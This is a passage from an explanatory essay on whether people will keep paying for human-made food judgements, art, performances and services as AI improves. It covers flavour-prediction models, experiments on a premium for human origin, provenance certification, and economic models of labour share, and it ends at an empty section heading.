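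Electronic noses and tongues are good at telling products apart. In 2022 a team in Sydney reported that its electronic nose identified the brands of six whiskies with 96% accuracy. An electronic tongue developed at Penn State could detect watered-down milk and distinguish between similar fizzy drinks. In results published in 2024, it was about 80% accurate when people chose which features of the signal to use, and over 95% accurate when a neural network chose them. These devices could take over some of the checks that factory tasters now make to keep batches consistent. But a device can identify a whisky every time without any information about whether people enjoy it.

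Models that predict human responses are a more serious challenge to tasters. In 2023 Brian Lee, Alexander Wiltschko and colleagues trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules and the words people used to describe their smells. They then had the model and a panel of 15 trained people describe the smells of 400 new molecules. For 53% of the molecules, the model came closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist did. Wiltschko later founded Osmo, a company that develops this technology.

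This makes the model roughly as good as one trained person, but companies use panels because an average is more reliable than one person's opinion. If tasters' errors are independent and about the same size, averaging n tasters divides the typical error by the square root of n, so a panel of 15 has about 26% of one taster's error. Companies therefore still have good reason to hire a panel if a model only matches an individual. However, the model can describe another thousand molecules at almost no cost.

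The food researcher grants that Osmo's model works well for single molecules, but says the method won't transfer to food, which contains many different molecules. Beer is a counterexample to the broader claim that flavour can't be digitised. In 2024 Michiel Schreurs, Kevin Verstrepen and colleagues in Belgium measured more than 200 chemical properties in each of 250 beers. They trained models on these measurements, a tasting panel's scores and 180,000 online reviews. The best model could use a beer's chemistry to predict its flavours and how much drinkers liked it. The model also identified compounds that should make beer more popular. The researchers added these compounds to commercial beers, and tasters preferred the altered versions.

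Beer is an easier case than steak, because a mouthful is a fair sample of the glass and there is nothing to chew. The model still learned from tasters' scores, and the researchers used additional tasters to check the improved beers. But once trained, such a model can screen thousands of recipes, so that people taste only the most promising. A company then needs fewer tasters per new product, though it may develop more products.

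The researcher expects the opposite, and jokingly imagines a factory that produces thousands of experimental foods a day, where people who have lost their jobs to AI queue with spoons for their "Universal Basic Ingestion". Still, a company could reasonably want many more tasters if AI made new recipes almost free and texture remained hard to measure. Most people can eat and give an honest opinion, and the work would have to be shared because nobody can taste all day.

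The case for paying tasters depends on their ability to judge food better than instruments can, so better instruments would weaken it. No one can know for certain that people like a food until they eat it, but once a model's predictions are nearly always right, a company can leave that last check to its customers, who pay for the food.

### Better pleasures from machines

If AI gets good at predicting what people enjoy, it can also give them more of it. A kitchen robot might learn from a few hundred meals how one man likes his eggs. Machines might also give better massages or design a swimming pool that feels like a mountain lake. The man would still be the one enjoying these things, and he would probably enjoy them more, but the cook and the masseur would be at risk of losing their work.

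Whether he benefits depends on what the AI tries to increase. How much people eat is far easier to record than how much they enjoy it. Kevin Hall and colleagues published an experiment in 2019 in which 20 adults spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a minimally processed one, eating as much as they wanted. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, although they rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. An AI system trained on how much they ate would have rated the ultra-processed food as much better.

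A machine could eventually produce the pleasure of eating without any food. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a tank where electrodes in people's brains could give them any experience they liked. He thought most of us would refuse to enter, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. Some of this reluctance may be attachment to the life we know. When Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, nearly half said they would stay. People in the tank would still have their own pleasures, so Reid's test does not rule it out. But they would no longer be swimming in the cold water of a real lake, or need a body that can swim.

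Even with better machines, other people will still want one thing from someone who is enjoying himself, which is to enjoy it with him. A woman who takes her husband dancing wants him to have a good time. A robot might dance better than he does, and if it had feelings it might even enjoy the evening more, but she wants her husband to enjoy it. Paying him wouldn't work either, since it would give him a reason to pretend to.

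## Whether people value and pay for human origin

The woman who takes her husband dancing wants to dance with him in particular. Most people who buy songs, pictures or coffee have never met the maker, so if they prefer human work, it must be because they care about provenance, meaning who or what made a thing, and how. They would then pay more for one of two identical paintings if they preferred its history.

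### Reasons to care who made a thing

Effort is one reason people value human origin. A buyer who learns that a carved chair took three months may admire it more than if a machine had cut it in three minutes. People who can't easily judge a thing's quality use the work that went into it as a guide, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. This doesn't reliably favour humans, though. *Humans versus AI* describes an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which people's bias against machine art weakened after they watched videos of robots physically making it.

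People also value achievement, and they measure it against what humans can normally do, as with Usain Bolt's sprint record, so better machines don't weaken this reason for valuing human origin.

Some buyers want contact with a particular maker. In Agglomerations' *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek describes a painting that had sold for $2 million as a Picasso but turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though it looked exactly right. Ozimek takes this as evidence that people pay for the human touch. But the forger was presumably human too. The owner had paid for Picasso's touch, which doesn't help an unknown painter compete with AI.

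Finally, human work is scarce. A potter can make only so many bowls, while a model can always produce another picture. Buyers who like owning what others can't have may therefore prefer the potter's work.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is the longest-running test of whether people still value a human achievement after machines surpass it. When Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, it wasn't obvious that professional chess would survive. Kasparov had wondered whether sponsors would still pay for championship matches and whether people would still play at all.

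Kasparov hoped that people and machines would play as teams, later nicknamed centaurs. In 1998 he tried this in a match against Veselin Topalov, with both men allowed to consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but with them the two drew 3–3. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters with computers. For some years, a good team could beat the best program playing alone, and Kasparov recommended the same partnership for other kinds of work.

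The advantage of human-computer teams over chess programs alone didn't last. In correspondence chess, where the rules let players consult programs for days over each move, top players' games now nearly all end in draws, because a player who follows the program is very hard to beat and overruling it rarely helps. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in less than a day, then played a hundred games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs at the time, without losing any. That match is weaker evidence, because with no humans on either side it couldn't show that teams had become pointless.

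Ordinary chess has been much more popular than centaur chess, in which humans play with computer help. At the end of 2022 The New York Times reported that the game hadn't been so popular since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972. The pandemic, online streaming and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* all helped, so a preference for human players doesn't fully explain the boom. But fans do choose to watch humans. Championships between chess programs are free to watch online and played at a level no human can reach, yet they attract tiny audiences by comparison. Many broadcasts of human games show a program's live evaluation beside the board, so viewers know about a blunder before the grandmaster does.

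The preference for human players is genuine, since it persists when machines play better. It may not extend far beyond contests, because spectators want to see which person wins, while a customer who needs a contract drafted has no such interest in the lawyer.

### Jobs that older machines could have taken

Ozimek looks for the same preference in ordinary work. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists for background music. Recordings were a bigger threat, and after *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronised sound to feature films in 1927, the Music Defense League spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music". But more than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850.

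A reader replied in the comments that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. On those figures, musicians' share of the population is about 55% of what it was in 1900. Ozimek concedes that the musicians who accompanied silent films lost their jobs for good. Cinema audiences were content with recorded music, although people still wanted live bands in bars.

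His service jobs are harder to interpret. The United States still has 1.9 million waiters despite ordering tablets in restaurants, but a tablet can't carry plates, so many waiters may still have jobs because machines can't do all of their work. The country also has 3.2 million cashiers despite self-checkout, though few customers would pay extra to deal with a person. Self-checkout requires shoppers to do the scanning themselves and makes stealing easier. About 67,500 travel agents remain, down from more than 100,000 around 2000.

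Ozimek points out that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets and often employ additional people to pull out chairs or advise on wine. The technology is just as available to these restaurants, and their customers pay for the extra staff.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas recounts that Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer workers, then decided that this had been a mistake. The company is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and better seats had led more customers to stay.

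What a company does with its own money is more convincing evidence than a survey. But Starbucks changed several things at once, including adding comfortable chairs, so customers may not have been responding to human contact. Extra staff also shorten the queue. Customers don't seem to mind that the espresso still comes from a push-button machine.

### What people say about human work

Researchers can isolate the effect of provenance by changing only what people believe about a work's origin. The simplest method, though, is to ask people their opinions. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) showed 70 people, mostly students, art presented with signs of the effort behind it. Afterwards, 51 of them (72.9%) said they would pay more for human-made creative work. The yes-or-no question did not measure how much more they would pay, and no one had to pay anything.

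East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a study at the university in which human and AI art produced similar emotional responses, but people judged the human art to be more complex and worth more.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments, with 2,965 people, that kept the pictures the same and changed the labels. AI labels consistently lowered people's estimates of a picture's worth, by 62% in the last experiment. The effect on ratings of colour and complexity was smaller, and it disappeared in some of the experiments.

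Columbia Business School, where the three researchers worked, summarises the results as good news for artists, since people valued human-labelled art more when they saw it beside AI-labelled art. The evidence that people also put a higher price on it is weak. In one experiment, 789 people judged two paintings in turn. When the second had a human label, its creativity score averaged 4.85 among people who had just seen an AI-labelled painting and 4.62 among those who had seen another human-labelled one. Their estimates of its price were $153 and $148, which is no real difference. A repeat with 709 people found a bigger gap, $168 against $133, but the estimates varied so widely that the gap could still be due to chance.

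The loss from an AI label was much clearer and didn't depend on comparison, since people placed a lower value on even the first painting they judged if it was labeled as AI-made. So these participants mostly marked AI work down. Comparing human work with AI work made the human work seem more creative but didn't reliably make it seem more valuable.

Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found the opposite pattern in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*. According to MIT Sloan, people rated content more highly when they knew a human had made it, but knowing AI had made it didn't put them off. The results may differ because the effect of a label depends on what people would have assumed without it. Horton and colleagues ran their first experiments in 2017 and 2018, when people took most unlabelled pictures for human work, so they learned nothing new from a human label. If people now start to assume an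 unlabelled picture came from AI, a human label should have a larger effect.

Whether people prefer human art also depends on how researchers ask. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports two experiments. When 102 people had to choose between pictures side by side, they tended to prefer the human ones. When 250 people rated pictures one at a time, the preference didn't reliably appear. Visitors to an art fair compare works much as the first group did, while people who leave a playlist running all afternoon hardly judge the songs at all.

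### What people give up for human work

Far fewer experiments make people pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. The story was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the readers were left to believe that Brown was the author, while the other half learned that it was ChatGPT.

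The story stopped as the professor began to answer a student's email. Readers then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of dull typing, up to six, they would do for it. As in the computer-game experiment, a random draw set the price, so readers did best by answering honestly.

Readers who were told that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than readers who weren't, with the largest drops for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But the two groups' average payments differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the amount of typing they offered to do differed by less than 2%. They also spent about the same time reading. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Within that group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't,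 but offered about the same amount of money.

This result rules out a large premium for human origin but not a small one. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 4.8 cents more in payment. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations should therefore lower payment for the AI story by about 1.3 cents, or 7% of the average offer. A back-calculation from the published figures suggests that the experiment could rule out only losses above roughly 2.5 cents. The lower ratings may therefore have reduced payment by the expected amount without the experiment detecting it.

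The readers had also already read half the story, and anyone who wants to know how a story ends will want to know regardless of who wrote it. In a shop, a buyer can reject a book on seeing the author's name. People may also pay more for human work when friends can see them do so, but these payments were private.

Other experiments that measured willingness to pay had different results. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence of a human premium for their small computer games. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) reports that Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker reached a similar conclusion about art in a 2025 laboratory study, *No silver lining*. By contrast, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports that listeners preferred AI songs to human ones, but that disclosing the AI's role reduced both their wish to hear a song again and the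 amount they would pay for it.

Pop listeners accounted for most of that drop. An earlier experiment by the same researchers used only electronic dance music, and the AI label made no difference to ratings. Perhaps the label matters more to pop fans because they are following a singer, while dance-music fans have enjoyed machine-made sounds for forty years.

### One copy or many

Scarcity can raise what people will pay for a product, whether or not a human made it. In an experiment, Imas and Kristof Madarasz told some participants that a random subset of people would be unable to get a product. Willingness to pay for the same product roughly doubled. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off, and the exclusion was random, so it wasn't a sign of quality. They apparently just liked having something that others couldn't have.

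A manufacturer can exploit the appeal of scarcity by selling limited-edition trainers from an automated factory. Scarcity gives human makers an advantage only if people more readily believe that human work is scarce. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this by having people bid for physical art prints, varying the number of copies and the role they said AI had played in making them. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a work seem reproducible, however few copies exist.

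Those percentages compare the price of a sole copy with the price of one of many copies, separately for each kind of print. If a human print and an AI print would each sell for $10 when there were many copies, they would sell for $14.40 and $12.10 as sole copies, so the human artist would earn 19% more. If the AI print were prettier and sold for $12 when there were many copies, its sole copy would sell for $14.52, slightly more than the human one.

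The artist can also claim this bonus only once per picture, because a design sold to ten thousand people is no longer exclusive, whether a person or an AI made it. The perception that human work is more exclusive may also change, since an AI company could delete a model's settings after one print, while most digital art by humans is easy to copy.

### Guessing who made a picture

All of these experiments gave people information about origin, whether true or not. Online, people usually have to guess. *Beauty Is Human*, by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, examines those guesses using a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in autumn 2024. In the test, 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

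At the end of the test, 9,152 people chose a favourite picture that they had also judged. They had called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each person said "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. The difference was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4).

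People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a human made it, which would be a human premium based on a guess. Or they may infer that a person must have made a picture that moves them. Some other impression, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate, could lead them both to like a picture and to guess that a human made it. Because they named their favourite last, they may also have chosen a picture they had already called human just to keep their answers consistent.

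The data fit several of these readings. If believing in a human maker increases enjoyment, the link should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. It was 24.8 points among those with the lowest opinion of AI art and 16.6 among those with the highest. But 16.6 points is still a large link among people with no apparent dislike of AI, which suggests that dislike can't fully explain it. Recognising famous human paintings can't fully explain it either, because the link was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

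Chen and colleagues then examined the opposite order of questions by reanalysing Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which readers who saw no labels rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. With each extra point on a seven-point quality scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say "human". This held equally for human and AI poems. Readers rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30 against 4.18), so in this set they would have guessed more accurately if they had credited the poems they liked more to AI.

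Readers rated poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-written. In other groups, telling readers that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written the poems raised scores by 0.81 points. The similar size of these differences suggests that guesses and labels might affect scores in the same way, but doesn't prove it. The labels also included famous names such as Shakespeare, which may themselves have raised scores.

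Nobody bought anything in either study, and the people who took the picture test were volunteers from one blog's readership. Still, the results are discouraging for human artists. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and four in five of those believed a human had made it. If buyers assume that a human made whatever they like, an attractive AI picture can sell for the extra they would pay for human work.

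### A marketplace that admitted AI pictures

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock-image website where buyers could tell which images were AI-generated. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images and required sellers to label them, but it kept AI images out of some markets, such as news illustration. Goldberg and Lam compared how the open and closed markets changed so that they wouldn't mistake a general rise in demand for an effect of AI. Their sample covered 3.2 million images and 62,000 producers.

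Waikar (2025) reports in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that markets open to AI images received 78% more new images a month than closed ones, almost entirely because of AI. The number of artists working without AI fell by 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of non-AI images dropped. The remaining non-AI images were better on average, and Goldberg thinks the artists who left were the weaker ones.

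These buyers spent real money, could see the labels and still bought AI pictures instead of human ones. Some may have preferred human work, but too few to protect the artists. But a stock-image site is about the least favourable place to look for a human premium. A dentist who buys a picture of a smiling family for a leaflet, for example, doesn't plan to tell patients who took it. The closed markets also sold different kinds of image from the open ones, so part of the gap may be due to differences in what buyers wanted during those years.

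### Why games, art and performances differ

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in what the buyers were getting. Someone who plays a computer game for a minute is then done with it, and an anonymous designer adds nothing to the experience. The dentist's leaflet is similar. Customers in such markets judge a product by what it does, so a label saying who made it matters little to them.

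Fine art is different because buyers keep it, show it to visitors and tell stories about it, and those stories can involve a machine. Columbia Business School notes that a portrait of Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million in November 2024. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that an auction of AI-related art raised $728,784, including $277,200 for one work by the artist Refik Anadol. Collectors evidently accept art made with AI if it comes with a famous name or a historic first, but most artists can offer neither.

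People at a live performance may be paying to be in the room with the performer, which a recording of the same notes can't replace. But they sometimes accept a substitute. *ABBA Voyage*, which opened in London in 2022, has sold millions of tickets to see digital likenesses of the band's four singers. The show also has live musicians, and its audience had loved the real singers for decades, so its sales may be weak evidence of what an invented digital band could charge.

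The measurements also differ. People can rate AI art lower without spending anything, as others did with comforting replies labelled as AI, and they may do so partly to express disapproval of AI. When they have to pay, they weigh that disapproval against other uses for the money.

### Proving that a person made it

Human makers can earn a premium for human origin only if buyers can tell which works are theirs. The picture test suggests that inspecting the finished work is becoming useless for this, and engineers can try to fix any flaw that gives AI away.

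Certifiers who check finished work also struggle when AI work far outnumbers human work. Suppose a music service receives 1,000 human songs and 9,000 AI songs, all presented as human. Its checks pass every human song and catch 90% of the AI ones. The service then labels 1,000 human songs and 900 AI songs as human, so a listener who pays extra for the label gets AI nearly half the time. If AI submissions grow tenfold and the checks stay as good, 90% of the songs labeled human will be AI. Raising the premium makes this worse because it gives people more reason to pass off AI songs as human.

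A certifier can instead check how the work was made, just as organic-food inspectors visit the farm because they can't tell from a carrot how it was grown. Participants in Sultana and colleagues' survey chose videos of the artist at work as the clearest sign of effort. But videos can be faked, and the researchers found that signs of effort also improved people's opinions of AI work.

Camera makers have tried to prove where photographs come from by having some cameras attach a cryptographic signature to each one, so that software can check whether anyone has altered the file since. The signature identifies the camera but doesn't show what was in front of the lens, so a photograph of an AI picture on a screen would also carry a valid signature. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user discovered that one camera, in multiple-exposure mode, would sign a picture it hadn't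 taken.

Writers have no device like a camera that can record how their work was made, so the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, relies on their word. To use its "Human Authored" mark, introduced in 2025, authors declare that a person wrote the book, apart from minor help such as spell-checking. Readers can then blame the author if the declaration is false, but someone who publishes many novels under different invented names has little to lose by lying.

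Friedrichsen and colleagues mention that in March 2026 Hachette withdrew a horror novel over concerns that AI had helped write it. The publisher clearly thought that origin mattered to its readers or its reputation. But if publishers act on suspicion, they may also withdraw books by honest authors whose prose sounds like a chatbot's.

All of these schemes need a rule for how much AI a work can involve and still count as human-made. The European Union's AI Act requires some labelling, but Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that a musician can use AI for the lyrics or the backing without a label, as long as a human keeps final oversight of the whole process. In the experiments by Horton and colleagues, people valued joint work by an artist and an AI more than work by AI alone but less than work by a human alone. Labelling joint work as just "human" or "AI" would therefore mislead buyers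 who care about the difference.

The most convincing way to prove that a person made something is to let people watch. Blaine Horton suggests that a museum could have an artist paint in the lobby and then sell the picture. That would prove that the artist painted it, though the design might still have come from an AI model. Chess has the same problem, because a player can make every move by hand while a computer chooses them. At the Sinquefield Cup in 2022, after Magnus Carlsen withdrew amid suspicions of cheating, the organisers delayed the broadcast of moves by fifteen minutes and scanned players more thoroughly. Concert audiences have also been fooled. The pop duo Milli Vanilli lost their Grammy award in 1990 because other people had sung on their records.

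Strong proof of who made a work is expensive. A buyer spending $2 million on a Picasso can afford laboratory tests and a historian to trace its past owners, though these checks sometimes miss a forgery. An illustrator selling a $15 print can't spend $50 proving she drew it, even if every customer would pay $5 more for that proof.

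## Whether these goods can support human incomes

Whether most people could live on work that customers want humans to do depends on total spending on that work and on how many workers share the money. We couldn't work this out from the illustrator's extra $5 a print, even if she could prove at no cost that she drew her prints.

Economists can judge whether these goods support human incomes by looking at wages or at labour share, the fraction of all income that goes to human work. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an economy produces $100 of income, of which workers get $60. If AI makes the economy ten times as large but the labour share falls to 10%, workers get $100, two-thirds more than before, while the income of those who own machines, land and companies rises from $40 to $900.

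The American labour share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, according to Haver Analytics, an economic data company. The further fall that many people expect from AI had not appeared by early 2026.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the theory of comparative advantage, which they developed to explain trade between countries. Suppose a robot can draft twenty contracts or tidy ten gardens in an hour, while a woman can draft one contract or tidy two gardens. The robot is better at both. But in the time it takes to tidy one garden, the robot could draft two contracts, while the woman could draft only half a contract in the time she takes. She therefore has a comparative advantage in gardening. When she tidies two gardens, she frees twelve minutes of the robot's time, which is enough for four contracts, so leaving her idle would be a waste. Susskind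 gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, who should still play football even if he were also the world's fastest knitter.

The same example shows how little she might earn. The robot does an hour of her work in twelve minutes, so nobody will pay her more per hour than twelve minutes of the robot's time costs. She can earn at most $10 an hour if the robot costs $50 an hour, and at most 20 cents if it costs $1.

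Comparative advantage protects wages only while machines are scarce. If there are few robots, each has plenty of valuable contracts to draft, so an hour of its time stays expensive. But if factories can keep building more of them, the price of that hour falls towards the cost of making and running a robot.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, add that economists using trade theory take a country's workers as given and ask what they should produce, usually without asking whether their wages would keep them alive. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once machines can do any job for less than a human needs to subsist. In their example, replacing a worker in the hardest job initially costs $1 billion, subsistence costs $1,000, and the cost of the machines halves every two years. The machines would cost less than subsistence after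 about 40 years, or roughly one working life.

Cheaper machines should also make food and housing cheaper, so wages would buy less only if they fell faster than the cost of living. Korinek and Juelfs think this is likely if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into products.

The economist Philip Trammell is less worried about wages. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he notes that in the simplest models, wages rise once machines can do everything, because people gain from trading with the machines. Italians likewise earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But he also thinks that wages could fall to zero.

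Comparative advantage guarantees people some work only if hiring them doesn't disrupt production. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that companies may organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed that a human in such a process could slow production or lower the quality of the whole product. The argument from comparative advantage is more reliable for jobs that stand alone, such as tidying a garden.

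### Preferences, morals and nostalgic jobs

Susskind counts comparative advantage as one of three limits on automation that would remain even if machines did every job better. Another is preference, since people may want a human to do a job because they find beauty in how a person made something, admire human achievement, or want someone to share their feelings. The third is moral and covers tasks that people think a human ought to do, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding to fire a weapon.

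He finds a weakness in each. Comparative advantage may crowd workers into a shrinking set of tasks, and in some of his own models their wages fall to zero. Other economists reach more optimistic results by assuming that the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit people. The weakness in relying on a preference for humans is that few people would keep that preference no matter how much better the machine became.

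How long a moral limit on AI lasts depends on the reason for it. If judges should be human because humans explain their decisions better, a machine that gave better explanations would remove the objection to machine judges. If only a fellow human has the right to judge someone, better machines make no difference. Limits of this second kind are very durable, but they may not employ many people, because a law that requires a human judge doesn't prevent one judge from signing a hundred AI-drafted rulings a day.

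Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people would give to humans even though machines could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They think such jobs could keep wages above subsistence, but only if there are enough of them and three assumptions hold. Customers must be able to tell humans from machines, they must still want humans when the machines have an equal or better record, and people must have enough income to pay one another.

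Buyers have trouble recognising pictures made by humans, which casts doubt on the first assumption, and the experiments in which people had to pay cast some doubt on the second. The third gets less attention. Patel raised it in the interview, pointing out that people who earn money serving others will spend some of it on things made by machines, and machines don't spend money on human services such as concerts.

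Suppose the owner of a robot factory spends $100 on live music, and every worker spends 60 cents of each dollar earned on other people's services. The musicians spend $60 this way, the people they hire spend $36, and so on, until total wages reach $250. If workers spend only 20 cents on other people's services, the total is $125. The rest of the money goes back to the owners of machines, so workers can keep earning only if those owners keep spending it on workers' services, or if workers own some of the machines themselves.

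### Imas's case for the relational sector

Imas expects this spending to be large. His term "relational sector" covers goods and services whose value depends on the human who provides them, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, art and craft.

His argument starts with AI making ordinary goods cheap, which raises real incomes because the same pay buys more. A family that used to spend $30,000 of its $50,000 income on food, clothes and furniture might get them for $10,000 and have $40,000 left instead of $20,000. As people get richer, Imas argues, they spend a growing share of their money on the relational sector. One reason is that they enjoy having what others can't have, as in his experiments on exclusivity, and this desire is hard to satisfy because they can always compare themselves with someone else.

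Finally, human services stay expensive while many goods get cheaper, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four players, so productivity gains that halve the cost of a chair do little to lower the cost of a concert. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) cites estimates that the prices of healthcare, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods since 1950. Over seventy years, that makes these services roughly one and a half to two and a half times as expensive, relative to goods, as they were at the start. In Imas's view, this keeps money flowing to workers.

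Farming is his main precedent. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Americans eat more than they did then but spend a smaller share of their income on food. Workers moved first into factories and then into services.

Such shifts can come from a price effect, in which a sector that becomes more productive gets cheaper and people can spend less on it, or from an income effect, in which people want different things as they get richer. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) separates the two using a model fitted to household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. Imas reports that income effects explained over 75% of the shifts between sectors. If that continues, growth from AI should change what people buy even if AI cuts costs equally in every sector.

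He sees the same pattern among households today. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Nearly 50 million Americans already work in the sectors he has in mind.

This evidence shows that richer people buy more services, but not that they want humans to provide them. Throughout the period that Comin and colleagues studied, machines couldn't do most service jobs, so anyone who wanted more teaching had to hire more teachers. A rich family that pays for a tutor may want a person who knows their son, or may just want him to pass chemistry. Imas admitted to Patel that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational. To find out, economists would have to ask customers how much more they would pay for each service if a human did some part of it.

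The cost disease may also work differently with advanced AI. In the past, orchestras had to raise musicians' pay partly because musicians could leave for better-paid jobs in more productive industries. If AI takes those jobs, a nurse's pay will depend on how much people want nursing and how many people who lost other jobs, such as accountants, have retrained as nurses. Her pay might still buy more than it does now, because other goods would be cheaper.

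Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall as AI spreads, and argues only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy.

### Experience and responsibility as sources of pay

Wong offers a different reason to expect good pay for human work. He argues that AI learns from records, whereas some skills come only from living through a situation, such as a teacher's sense of when a pupil has stopped listening. In his model, AI cannot acquire these skills at any price. As AI makes other work cheaper, people spend more on tasks that need these skills. Pay for them then rises above pay for ordinary cognitive skill, if the tasks left to humans rely on them heavily enough.

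His example is IKEA, which introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021. Within two years, Billie was resolving about 47% of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers, who brought in about €1.3 billion. But chatbots were much worse at designing living rooms in those years than they are now, so the designers may have had only a temporary advantage.

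Wong's conclusion also follows largely from his assumption that no record can teach AI what a teacher learns by experience. But a company could film ten thousand classrooms, and AI might learn from the recordings to tell when pupils have stopped listening.

The economist Luis Garicano thinks most jobs that survive AI will have little to do with customers wanting a human. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he argues that employers buy bundles of tasks, and that AI replaces workers only when the tasks it can do can be cheaply separated from the rest. A 2013 study estimated a 94% chance that the work of accountants and auditors could be automated. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and the government expects their number to grow 5% by 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping clerks, whose tasks are easier to separate, to fall by 6%.

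An accountant also signs the audit and can lose her licence if it is wrong. Managers settle disputes that no contract covers, and colleagues accept their decisions partly because managers can lose their jobs. Garicano concedes that AI could in principle acquire such standing, but the courts, licences and company registers that support it took centuries to build. He may well be right about the next decade or two. Those jobs would then provide incomes for many people with no unusual taste or experience to sell, for as long as the institutions require a human.

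### A model with very high spending on humans

Trammell's essay in Forethought contains a simple model that makes an even stronger case for human incomes than Imas does, although Trammell doesn't expect it to come true. It measures a person's wellbeing, u, by the goods they consume:

u = 10(1 - e^-K) + (1 - e^-L)

K is the quantity of goods that machines provide for each person, L is the quantity that humans provide, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 units of wellbeing, and human goods at most 1. People in this model could live very well without any human goods.

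The first goods of either kind are worth most, and each extra one is worth less. The value of a little more of each is:

machine-made goods: 10e^-K

human goods: e^-L

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these values. Otherwise people could gain by buying less of one kind and more of the other. Spending is price times quantity, so the share that goes to human goods is:

human share = Le^-L / (Le^-L + 10Ke^-K)

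Machines can multiply, but there is at most one worker per person, so L stays at 1. The results are:

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human goods | Human share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

If machines make everything else without human help, the last column is also the labour share. It rises because the price of machine-made goods falls faster than their quantity grows. When K doubles from 5 to 10, the price of one unit falls by a factor of about 148, so total spending on these goods falls sharply.

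At K = 5, machine-made goods provide about 94% of people's wellbeing but account for only 48% of their spending. This is because prices reflect the value of one more unit, and someone who already has plenty of food and clothes would rather have a concert ticket than more of either.

Human goods are also a luxury in this model. At the prices for K = 5, a person with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none, the average person spends 52% of their budget on them, and the share for the very rich approaches 85%.

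The exact numbers don't matter much. Trammell shows that the labour share would rise towards 100% under any formula in which the benefit of machine-made goods has a ceiling and human goods remain scarce and desirable. Standard economic models tend to leave out this possibility because they combine all goods into a single quantity called output and assume that rich and poor people divide their spending the same way.

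### Why Trammell expects the labour share to fall

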